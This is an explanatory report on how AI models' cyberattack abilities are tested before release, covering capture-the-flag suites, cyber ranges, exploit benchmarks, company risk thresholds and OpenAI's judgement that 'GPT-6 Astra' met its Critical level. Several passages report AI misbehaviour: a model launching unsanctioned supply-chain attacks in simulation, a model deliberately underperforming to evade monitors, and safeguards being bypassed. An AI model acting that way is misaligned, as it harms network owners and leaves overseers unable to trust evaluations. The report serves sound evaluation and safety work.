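# Predicting what AI models can do in real cyberattacks: pre-release evaluation compared with real-world testing

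## What has to be predicted, and why models are not tried out on live networks

Before an AI company releases a new large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), the company, and often a government institute as well, tests how well the model can attack computers. When connected to the right software, a model can run programs, read the results and choose what to try next for hours without human help, so it can do much of what a human intruder does. The testers need to know before release what would happen if someone used the model to attack a network that other people depend on, such as a hospital's or a power company's, but they can almost never try it on a live network.

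The difficulty already appears in the companies' own rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorts its models by cyber risk. One way for a model to reach the top level, Critical, is to find previously unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. The definition concerns real systems, but the evidence came from preliminary evaluations, so someone had to judge how far the results applied to real systems.

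### The parts of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An attacker often needs several exploits in sequence to reach a goal, and such a sequence is called an exploit chain.

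Finding a vulnerability falls well short of completing an attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains in *FrontierCyber* that the flawed code may never run in the product as customers install it, that an attacker's input may not be able to reach it, or that the flaw may give an attacker nothing useful. So a headline that an AI system found a zero-day doesn't show that the system could have broken into anything.

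An intrusion into an organisation's network goes through stages. The attacker studies the target, gets into one machine, spreads to others, and finally reaches the goal, such as stealing records or shutting down the organisation. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, that real attacks involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks. The chance of failure grows with each step. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, and could never retry, would finish a 32-step attack less than one time in five. Models do retry, which is one reason nobody can calculate the success rate of a whole attack from the success rates of its parts.

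### Why nobody simply tries it

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime, even for research. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with intent to get at a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a tester who let a model choose its own target could still commit the offence. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, even temporarily. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The section defines "doing an act" to include causing one, which seems to cover a tester who starts a model and leaves it running. The maximum rises to 14 years for serious damage to things like the economy or the environment, and to life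 imprisonment where the act puts lives or national security at serious risk. All these offences require the person to know that the act is unauthorised, so a test that reaches a real network by accident, as several did in 2026, raises different legal questions from one deliberately aimed at a real network.

American law is about as broad. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code) forbids intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation to obtain information from it. The term covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including those abroad, which in practice means nearly anything on the internet. A failed attempt is also an offence. Victims can sue, for example where losses reach $5,000 within a year, and the statute counts the cost of responding to the intrusion and checking for damage as loss, so a test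 that damaged nothing could still leave the tester owing money. The statute exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for AI developers.

Security researchers in Britain have complained about this for years. In May 2026, Computer Weekly reported on a campaign for the government to include a public-interest defence in a planned reform of the 1990 Act. Some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, according to The Record, a security news site. One researcher told the site about entering a criminal's network during an investigation and then raising the matter with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Such an assurance is a weak basis for a testing programme. The National Security Bill, which is to carry the reform, was still pending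 on 3 December 2026, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

An attack is lawful if the network's owner permits it, and companies hire people to break into their own networks. But an owner's permission covers only that owner's machines, and a working network is connected to suppliers, cloud hosts and customers who have not agreed to an attack. If a model misjudges which machines it may attack, or crashes one that a hospital ward or payment system relies on, outsiders are harmed. The British Act's list of serious harms to human welfare includes disruption to money, food, water, energy, transport and health services, and these are roughly the services whose network security people most want to know about.

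Even if testing on live networks were legal and safe, it would still be a poor way to measure what a model can do. A model behaves differently from one run to the next, so testers have to repeat each run. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, completed one simulated takeover in three of ten attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it, so a single attempt would more likely than not have failed. On a live network, a second attempt is a different test because the first has left traces, the staff may be on alert, and someone may have fixed the flaw. Comparing two models has the same problem. Irregular makes this case against using the search for flaws in real systems as a benchmark, since the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck. Once someone has disclosed a flaw, finding it is no longer a fair test of discovery.

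### What testers use instead

The easiest substitute for a live network is an isolated task, usually a capture-the-flag (CTF) task. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a target system, and the model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve it. Marking is automatic, because the model either produces the flag or does not. Testers can run these tasks in large numbers and grade them by difficulty. The scale in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, ends at tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. Each task tests one or two skills in isolation. If a task uses a publicly documented flaw, the model may also be relying partly on a memorized answer.

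A cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines, comes closer to a whole attack. Testers can rebuild it after every run and count how many steps of an intrusion a model completes before it gets stuck. Ranges differ a lot in difficulty. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

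Neither of these involves a human attacker, but many real attacks do. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. The difference between the two groups measures how much the model adds, which a pass rate cannot do. In a biology example from the AI Security Institute, non-experts who used AI models to write a certain laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet, with a wide confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. These trials need recruits, supervision and time, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

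The closest lawful alternative to a real attack is an authorised test on real systems. An owner can let a model attack its own network within agreed limits, or a laboratory can buy or install real products and attack those. Irregular takes the second approach, using racks of physical phones and routers, along with widely used databases and other software, all running with many of their normal protections. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. They set the starting position and the goal, hide a value that the model can reach only by achieving the goal, and reset everything between runs. This restores much of the repeatability that hunting in the wild lacks, but not all of it, because real products receive updates and their flaws become public. Irregular therefore compares models only when they face the same version of the suite at the same time. The tests also have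 no security team watching the systems, though Irregular lists pressure from alerts and monitoring among the things it could add.

### From a score to a claim about a live network

Every testing method produces a score, but people want to know what a model can do in a real attack. Tests differ from real attacks in the target, the defenders, the attacker's effort, and the help that humans give.

Test targets are mostly easier than the networks people worry about, so models score higher on tests than they would against those networks. A capture-the-flag puzzle has a solution because somebody built one in. Ranges may also let the model skip a stage of the attack. The AI Security Institute limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems "where access to a network has been gained", so the claim did not cover gaining that access. Testing against a fixed target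 can also make the score too low, because a criminal with no particular victim in mind can try a thousand networks and, at a success rate of 1%, break into ten.

Missing defenders also make the score too high. On a real corporate network, software and sometimes people watch for odd behaviour and cut an intruder off. The Mythos Preview tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the AI Security Institute said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It is hard to tell how much too high the score is, because a model with no reason to avoid detection will set off alerts, and this is weak evidence of how well it could avoid detection if asked to.

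Differences in effort mostly lead tests to underestimate what an attacker could do with a model. Testers cap the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and a determined attacker can pay for more. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the AI Security Institute's ranges when it hit the cap of 100 million tokens. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated turns. In ordinary programming tests in late 2024, the best harnesses built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation, and the institute concedes that it may generally underestimate how well a model can perform. A claim about what a model can do in an attack is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, because the test score is probably too low for a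 state agency or a well-funded gang and may well be too high for a teenager with a monthly subscription, who will put in less effort than the testers did.

Human help can also bias a test score in either direction, although on balance the lack of help during most tests makes the score too low. Testers usually leave the model alone once a run starts, whereas a real attacker can step in when it gets stuck. But testers help beforehand by choosing the target, arranging the access and stating the goal, all of which a novice criminal would have to do alone.

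Evaluators can often tell the direction of these errors but seldom their size, so they cannot calculate the combined effect. Still, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can do at least that, against that kind of target and under those conditions. A model that fails might have succeeded with a bigger budget or an occasional hint from a person.

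### What a model can do, and what it does unasked

The discussion so far concerns capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when directed. Capability differs from propensity, which is how readily a model does something. For example, the AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on a test when told to, but as of that report it had seen no evidence of models trying this on their own.

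Capability and propensity matter for different cyberattack risks. The risk of criminals using a model depends on its capability, since the criminals supply the intention. The risk of a model attacking the wrong system during a harmless task depends on both. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a propensity test. The testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation and watched whether it would go out of bounds, for instance by a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A second language model simulated the entire environment, so no action touched a real machine. The test therefore provides good evidence about what the model attempts, but almost none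 about whether the attempts would have worked.

### Why safeguards-off results do not describe the public product

In that test and in the Zero Energy runs, the institute had switched off protections that OpenAI puts around the public version. Testing a model without the filters and refusals that ship with it is called safeguards-off testing. Testers do it because refusals hide what the model can do. A model that refuses every request scores zero whether it is harmless or extremely dangerous, and a company needs to know which it is before deciding how strong the protections have to be. The AI Security Institute warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use.

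The public version is harder to misuse. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Multiplying a safeguards-off score by the remaining 8.5% would not give the real risk, because an attack takes many requests, and one refusal may stop it or may only make the attacker reword the request. By the time of its trends report, the AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort needed had risen steeply for some kinds of request. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove the refusals and run it without the filters, so a safeguards-off test is fairly close to a test of the released model.

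## From a risk threshold to a testable claim

A developer first has to decide exactly what it is worried about, because no test can show whether a model is dangerous in general. Developers usually do this by threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack, what they would be after, what skills and tools they already have, and where in the attack a model would help them most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, advises companies to start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and trace the steps that lead there (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). The developer uses its threat model to set a threshold, a level of capability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. It then needs tests that provide evidence of whether a model has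 reached that level.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems patched and configured to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, in two ways. It can work "without human intervention" to find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". Or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

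OpenAI expects a High model to make familiar attacks more common, and a Critical model to create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. It requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical model, even one it doesn't plan to release. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

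The evidence comes from automated tests and slower investigations. For the automated tests, OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. A score can trigger a closer look through attacks supervised by experts or tests by outside companies, which check whether the automated results mean what they seem to mean. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all of this and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best harness it has, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of the model.

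Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, accurate as of January 2026, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to what people care about than a list of hacking skills, but it is harder to test because expected harm depends on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A test of the model can't measure most of that.

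Anthropic has moved away from naming tests in advance. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. The Forum's January comparison still listed a cyber entry for Anthropic, drawn from an older version of the policy, about greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into capability tiers and meets a requirement of California law. In the July policy, the company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. It admits that one company's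 idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

Meta's threshold may be the easiest to test. One of its levels is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and a second login step. A tester could build such a network and see whether the model can take it over. Meta's next level is harder to test because the model has to find and exploit critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them, and no laboratory test measures how fast defenders around the world work.

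Despite these differences, the Frontier Model Forum finds that most thresholds cover either helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or running a whole attack without human intervention. It also finds that companies have not agreed on what key terms mean, including how much help counts as "significant" and what counts as "state of the art" security in a target. The thresholds mostly leave out skilled, well-funded attackers such as state-backed groups, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm with it.

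On evidence, the Forum's advice is to combine several evaluations, since a single one will rarely settle the matter. It names five things to look for:

- help with planning an attack
- discovery of a new zero-day exploit
- development of complex malware
- gaining higher privileges or spreading inside a system
- an autonomous attack on a hardened target

In each case the model has to do significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use, so a model that plans attacks about as well as a search engine would not count. The Forum concedes that it is unclear which combination of results would be enough. Its report draws on discussions among the member firms, so it is a good guide to what they do but not an independent check on whether they do enough.

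### From recorded attacks to test tasks

Even a well-worded threshold doesn't specify which tasks to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a method for choosing them. Their premise is that attackers are held back by the resources an attack requires. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months, which puts it out of reach for most criminals. On this view, the main danger is that a model could greatly reduce the resources needed for a demanding stage of an attack, so testers should concentrate on the most demanding stages.

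The researchers first assembled a collection of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as well as experts, databases of major incidents and security companies' reports. They selected attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The paper counts seven types but lists six: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working), interception of communications, SQL injection (an attack on a website's database) and zero-day attacks.

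The records keep the method tied to what attackers really do, but they are a skewed sample. They cover only attackers Google noticed using AI, and those attackers used the models of the time for jobs the models could already do, such as researching a target or fixing a script. If a future model makes a quite different kind of attack practical, these records won't show it, so the team plans to keep updating the basket.

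The researchers next carry out what they call bottleneck analysis. A bottleneck is a phase of an attack where attackers usually struggle and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. The researchers divide each attack into seven phases, from studying the target to achieving the final goal, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For each phase, they ask how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the phase against many targets. They then judge how far a model could reduce these demands on the attacker.

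They worked with outside organisations to build 50 new tasks for the bottlenecks. They avoided published puzzles because a model may have seen the answers in training. Some tasks involve a single flaw in a single machine or program, others involve a small network, and a third group requires the model to act without setting off monitoring software. This third group covers an area that earlier work had neglected. Rodriguez and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations did little to test hiding or keeping access once inside.

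In the final step, testers run the tasks and combine the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much cheaper the model makes the attacks in the basket. They can give more weight to common attacks or to critical phases.

The first test used an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. The model solved 12 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. The team concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or help significantly with a high-impact one, and that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

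That conclusion was probably right for this model, but the test was a weak basis for it. The model could run only 30 commands per attempt, and a human intruder can easily type more than that in an afternoon. The tasks were also all capture-the-flag challenges that the model attempted alone, so the test did not measure how much faster a person would work with its help. The main result is a solve rate, and converting that into hours or money spent takes a further judgement.

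### Showing that a model cannot do something

A claim that a model cannot do something needs much more evidence than a claim that it can, because a failed test may only reflect a poor harness, a small budget or too few tries.

Repeating a test provides only limited evidence that a model can't do a task. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. A model with a success rate of about 3% would be equally likely to fail 100 times in a row, and that rate might be enough for a criminal with many targets. These figures apply only to the task as tested, and more repetitions wouldn't show what the model could have achieved with a better harness.

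*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It came from joint work by the UK government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer starts with the main claim, that the model has no capabilities posing unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. The template connects tools that developers already use: risk models, which describe how harm could happen; proxy tasks, which stand in for the abilities an attacker would need; and evaluations of the model on those tasks.

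For instance, a developer might claim that its model would not enable a small criminal group to shut down a hospital's network. This claim could rest on the narrower claim that the group would need help spreading from the first machine to the others. The developer might then support the whole argument by showing that the model fails a set of tasks that involve spreading through a network.

An inability argument could fail in at least three ways. The developer may have missed a route to harm, so none of the tests cover it. The proxy task may be harder than the real step, for example because a criminal could buy stolen passwords and skip the part the model failed. The testers may also not have drawn out the model's best performance. The argument is therefore strongest when testers have tried hard to make the model succeed and it still fails an easy task that every version of the attack requires.

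The argument also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI's alignment tests gave no sign that Astra usually does this, but the result makes a failed evaluation weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, testers who face this problem should either find a way to get the model's best performance or assume a cautiously high estimate of it.

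In November 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* described its template as suitable for some AI systems of the time. Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic ruled out that one of its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

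According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. It has since retired the capture-the-flag and vulnerability tests it used for that level, because the best models score so high that the tests no longer separate them.

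When a model passes its proxy tasks, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the capability, but still hasn't shown that it meets the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union, makes the same point about some evaluations. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed the threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a rating may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities.

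### From scores to damage

A developer could also try to estimate the harm directly. OpenAI says in the same document that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, although it describes its published risk tiers in words rather than numbers. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts, the share that succeed and the average damage per success. A benchmark score mainly helps to estimate the share that succeed. It may also help to estimate the number of attempts, since cheaper attacks are easier to repeat.

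The weakest assumption is the rule for converting a test score into a change in one of those quantities. If a model goes from solving 40% of a set of puzzles to solving 80%, real attacks might succeed twice as often, slightly more often, or no more often than before. Finding out would require comparing many real attackers who had the model with similar attackers who did not, but criminals do not publish data on how often they fail. The Frontier Model Forum lists the step from test performance to risk as an open question.

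The cost score that Rodriguez and colleagues propose shows how much can depend on this rule. If an attack has five stages that cost the same, and a model cuts the cost of four by 90% but is useless for the fifth, the average saving is 72%. An attacker who can pay for the fifth stage saves that much. An attacker who lacks the skill for it and can't hire anyone cannot carry out the attack, yet the score is the same. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect attackers to change their methods once some stages become cheap, which would make weights based on past attacks out of date. A score like this can help a company decide which abilities to watch, but a damage estimate built on it would mostly reflect the guesses used to convert the score into damage.

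### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. An inability argument had failed, but OpenAI had not yet claimed that Astra could do what the definition describes. The company isolated its test environments, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused work on the model that did not meet the new controls. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. The August pause was narrower, but OpenAI had not yet judged Astra to be Critical.

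On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards. Astra had done very well on automated exploit benchmarks. However, OpenAI's system card gives cut-off scores for several biology tests but none for cyber tests, so a reader cannot tell what result would have led to a different decision.

The most direct evidence came from two laboratory attacks on real, widely used software. In a browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. In an operating system, it found, within 12 hours, a way to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results strongly support the words "functional zero-day exploits". They also give reasonable support for "all severity levels", since a model that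 can do this can presumably exploit less severe flaws too.

The words "without human intervention" fit fairly well. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra did have the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, additional AI workers it could direct. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours. The experts then determined that this build lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. This one intervention hardly matters for the risk of misuse, because a criminal could give the same instruction, but it slightly weakens a claim of full autonomy.

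The evidence on whether the two targets counted as hardened was mixed. OpenAI describes both as hardened. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both accounts can be true because the industry has no agreed standard for how much protection makes a system hardened.

The words "many" and "critical" required the most judgement. OpenAI describes two targets from its own expert-led tests, and Irregular's results add several kinds of product, but it is debatable whether that amounts to many. A browser is critical in the sense that a huge number of people depend on it, but breaking into one is a different task from breaking into a power station's control system. The tests used real software in a laboratory, so they could not show how Astra would perform against a working organisation's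 network and the people defending it.

OpenAI had much less evidence for the second route to Critical, which is carrying out a novel attack from start to finish against a hardened target. The closest evidence came from Irregular's long attack scenarios, where Astra solved most of the challenges at least once. The definition requires only one of the two routes, so OpenAI did not need this one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, describes meeting the threshold in milder terms than the formal definition. OpenAI writes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". This description omits the word "critical" and allows a person to intervene as long as they don't direct everything. The published evidence supports this version better than it supports the formal definition.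 OpenAI still had good reason to apply the Critical safeguards, since waiting for proof of every part of the definition would have meant treating a model that could already break into a current browser as merely High.

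## Isolated tasks: capture-the-flag puzzles, exploit benchmarks and time horizons

Many of the numbers that companies quote when they release a model come from isolated tasks, in which the model attacks a single target to reach a single goal. A model's percentage score depends on which tasks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as success, so two similar scores can mean different things.

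### How a capture-the-flag suite works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and by July 2026 its suite had 96 isolated tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 that the institute uses to compare new models with old ones. They fall into four levels, according to the human experience a task typically requires:

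- 18 tasks for a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security
- 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in security
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code). The levels are based on judgements about people's expertise, and their definitions can change. In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, so "apprentice-level" may mean different things in two of its publications.

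In the 70-task comparison, a model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The score for a level is the average success rate. An average of 60% could come from a model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or from one that solves every task in 60% of its attempts. The second model is much more useful to an attacker who can retry, because it would solve any given task at least once in five attempts about 99% of the time.

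A suite like this is most useful for comparing models, since they all face the same tasks under the same limits. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months earlier. They also performed about equally when AISI ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

### Why Mythos Preview has two expert-level scores

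No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at this level, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. A few weeks later, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. That is below the 73% first reported for Mythos Preview but above the later comparison figure of 68.6% given in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

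Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a reason for the change. It probably isn't explained by the institute testing two versions of Mythos Preview, although Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a later one was much stronger. The Decoder and Digital Watch both report that Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts, whereas the later version completed it in six. A stronger version should also have raised the score.

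A fresh set of runs or a small change in the tasks more likely explains the difference between the two Mythos Preview scores. The expert scores in the GPT-5.5 comparison all fit a total of 105 attempts, which would be 21 tasks tried five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, and Mythos Preview's earlier 73% would be 77 successes. If every attempt were independent, chance would typically move a score like this by four or five percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The Decoder reports that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error. The gap between the two Mythos Preview scores is about as small.

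### Benchmarks built from real flaws

Other tests did show differences between the models. An exploit benchmark uses flaws found in real software instead of planted ones. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, so it has to write a working exploit but doesn't have to find the flaw.

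Most earlier benchmarks marked this kind of work as pass or fail, often counting a crash as a pass. Lee and Brumley instead award up to 16 marks for progress, grouped into five tiers. The model has to reach the flawed code, make the program misbehave, gain some control inside the engine, escape the barrier around the engine's memory, and finally run code of its own. A program awards the marks and changes the details each time, so a model can't earn a mark by claiming success or by pasting in a value that worked once.

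The nine models tested nearly always reached the flawed code, but most of those on public release stalled before the barrier. Mythos Preview, which was not on public release, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5, which had tied with Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, gained some control inside the engine on 13 flaws but never ran its own code in the main test. It did so on one flaw when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

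Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the model an input that triggers a flaw and two hours to extend it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The two benchmarks use different targets and give the models different tools, and a test that counts only the final step can turn a modest difference in skill into a much larger one in score. Results from several tests are therefore a better guide to how far one model is ahead of another than the ratio from any single test.

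These counts also depend on which defences are switched on. The main ExploitGym runs switch off standard protections, such as randomising the layout of a program's memory. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. ExploitBench keeps V8's protections on, which makes Mythos Preview's 18 successes there more impressive.

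Software usually has more than one flaw, so a model can succeed without doing what the testers asked. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it exploited a different flaw from the one in the task. Sometimes it found a more useful flaw nearby, and in rarer cases models concluded that the given flaw would not work and looked for another. Wang and colleagues use a second AI model as a judge to exclude such cases from the main score. This makes comparison cleaner, but it leaves out successes that would be just as useful to a criminal.

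### When the best models reach the top of the scale

The easier levels of AISI's suite saturated first, meaning they became too easy to separate the best models. The Decoder reports that all the leading models had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 reached 99% at practitioner level. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's April 2026 safety report for that model, still listed the company's capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a set of known website flaws. By September, OpenAI had replaced both with harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

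Lee and Brumley published one of the replacements, ExploitBench, in mid-May. Less than four months later, in early September, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 100%. OpenAI gives a model full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise gives partial credit for the marks it earned. Astra therefore ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

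OpenAI suspected that contamination, meaning exposure to test material during training, had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in V8, and used that one instead. Lee and Brumley had anticipated part of this problem, and their marking program gave no credit to 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, which a model might copy from a published write-up. But a model can still pass that check by recalling a different flaw, because an old version of V8 contains others that have since become public.

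OpenAI responded by building a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The launch announcement also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. Readers can compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests by using the system card and announcement together.

| Test | Material | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
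|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 older V8 flaws, with patches | Best of five attempts, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent V8 flaws | Running code through the specified flaw | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Running code through the specified flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, all but one with flaws not yet public | Retrieving the flag | 4.5% | 45.5% |
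| SRE-Bench | 262 program files made from 19 private programs | Meeting all six reverse-engineering objectives, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |

The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much of Astra's ability was memory, because OpenAI changed much more than the age of the flaws. The new version tests official releases of Chrome as well as V8 on its own, and the model has to use the specified flaw. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit within the rules, so the highest achievable score may be below 100%. The scoring also seems stricter. A score of 39.0% can't be a simple count of flaws exploited, since each of the 20 flaws would be worth five percentage points. It looks like an average over many attempts, whereas the original score takes the best of five.

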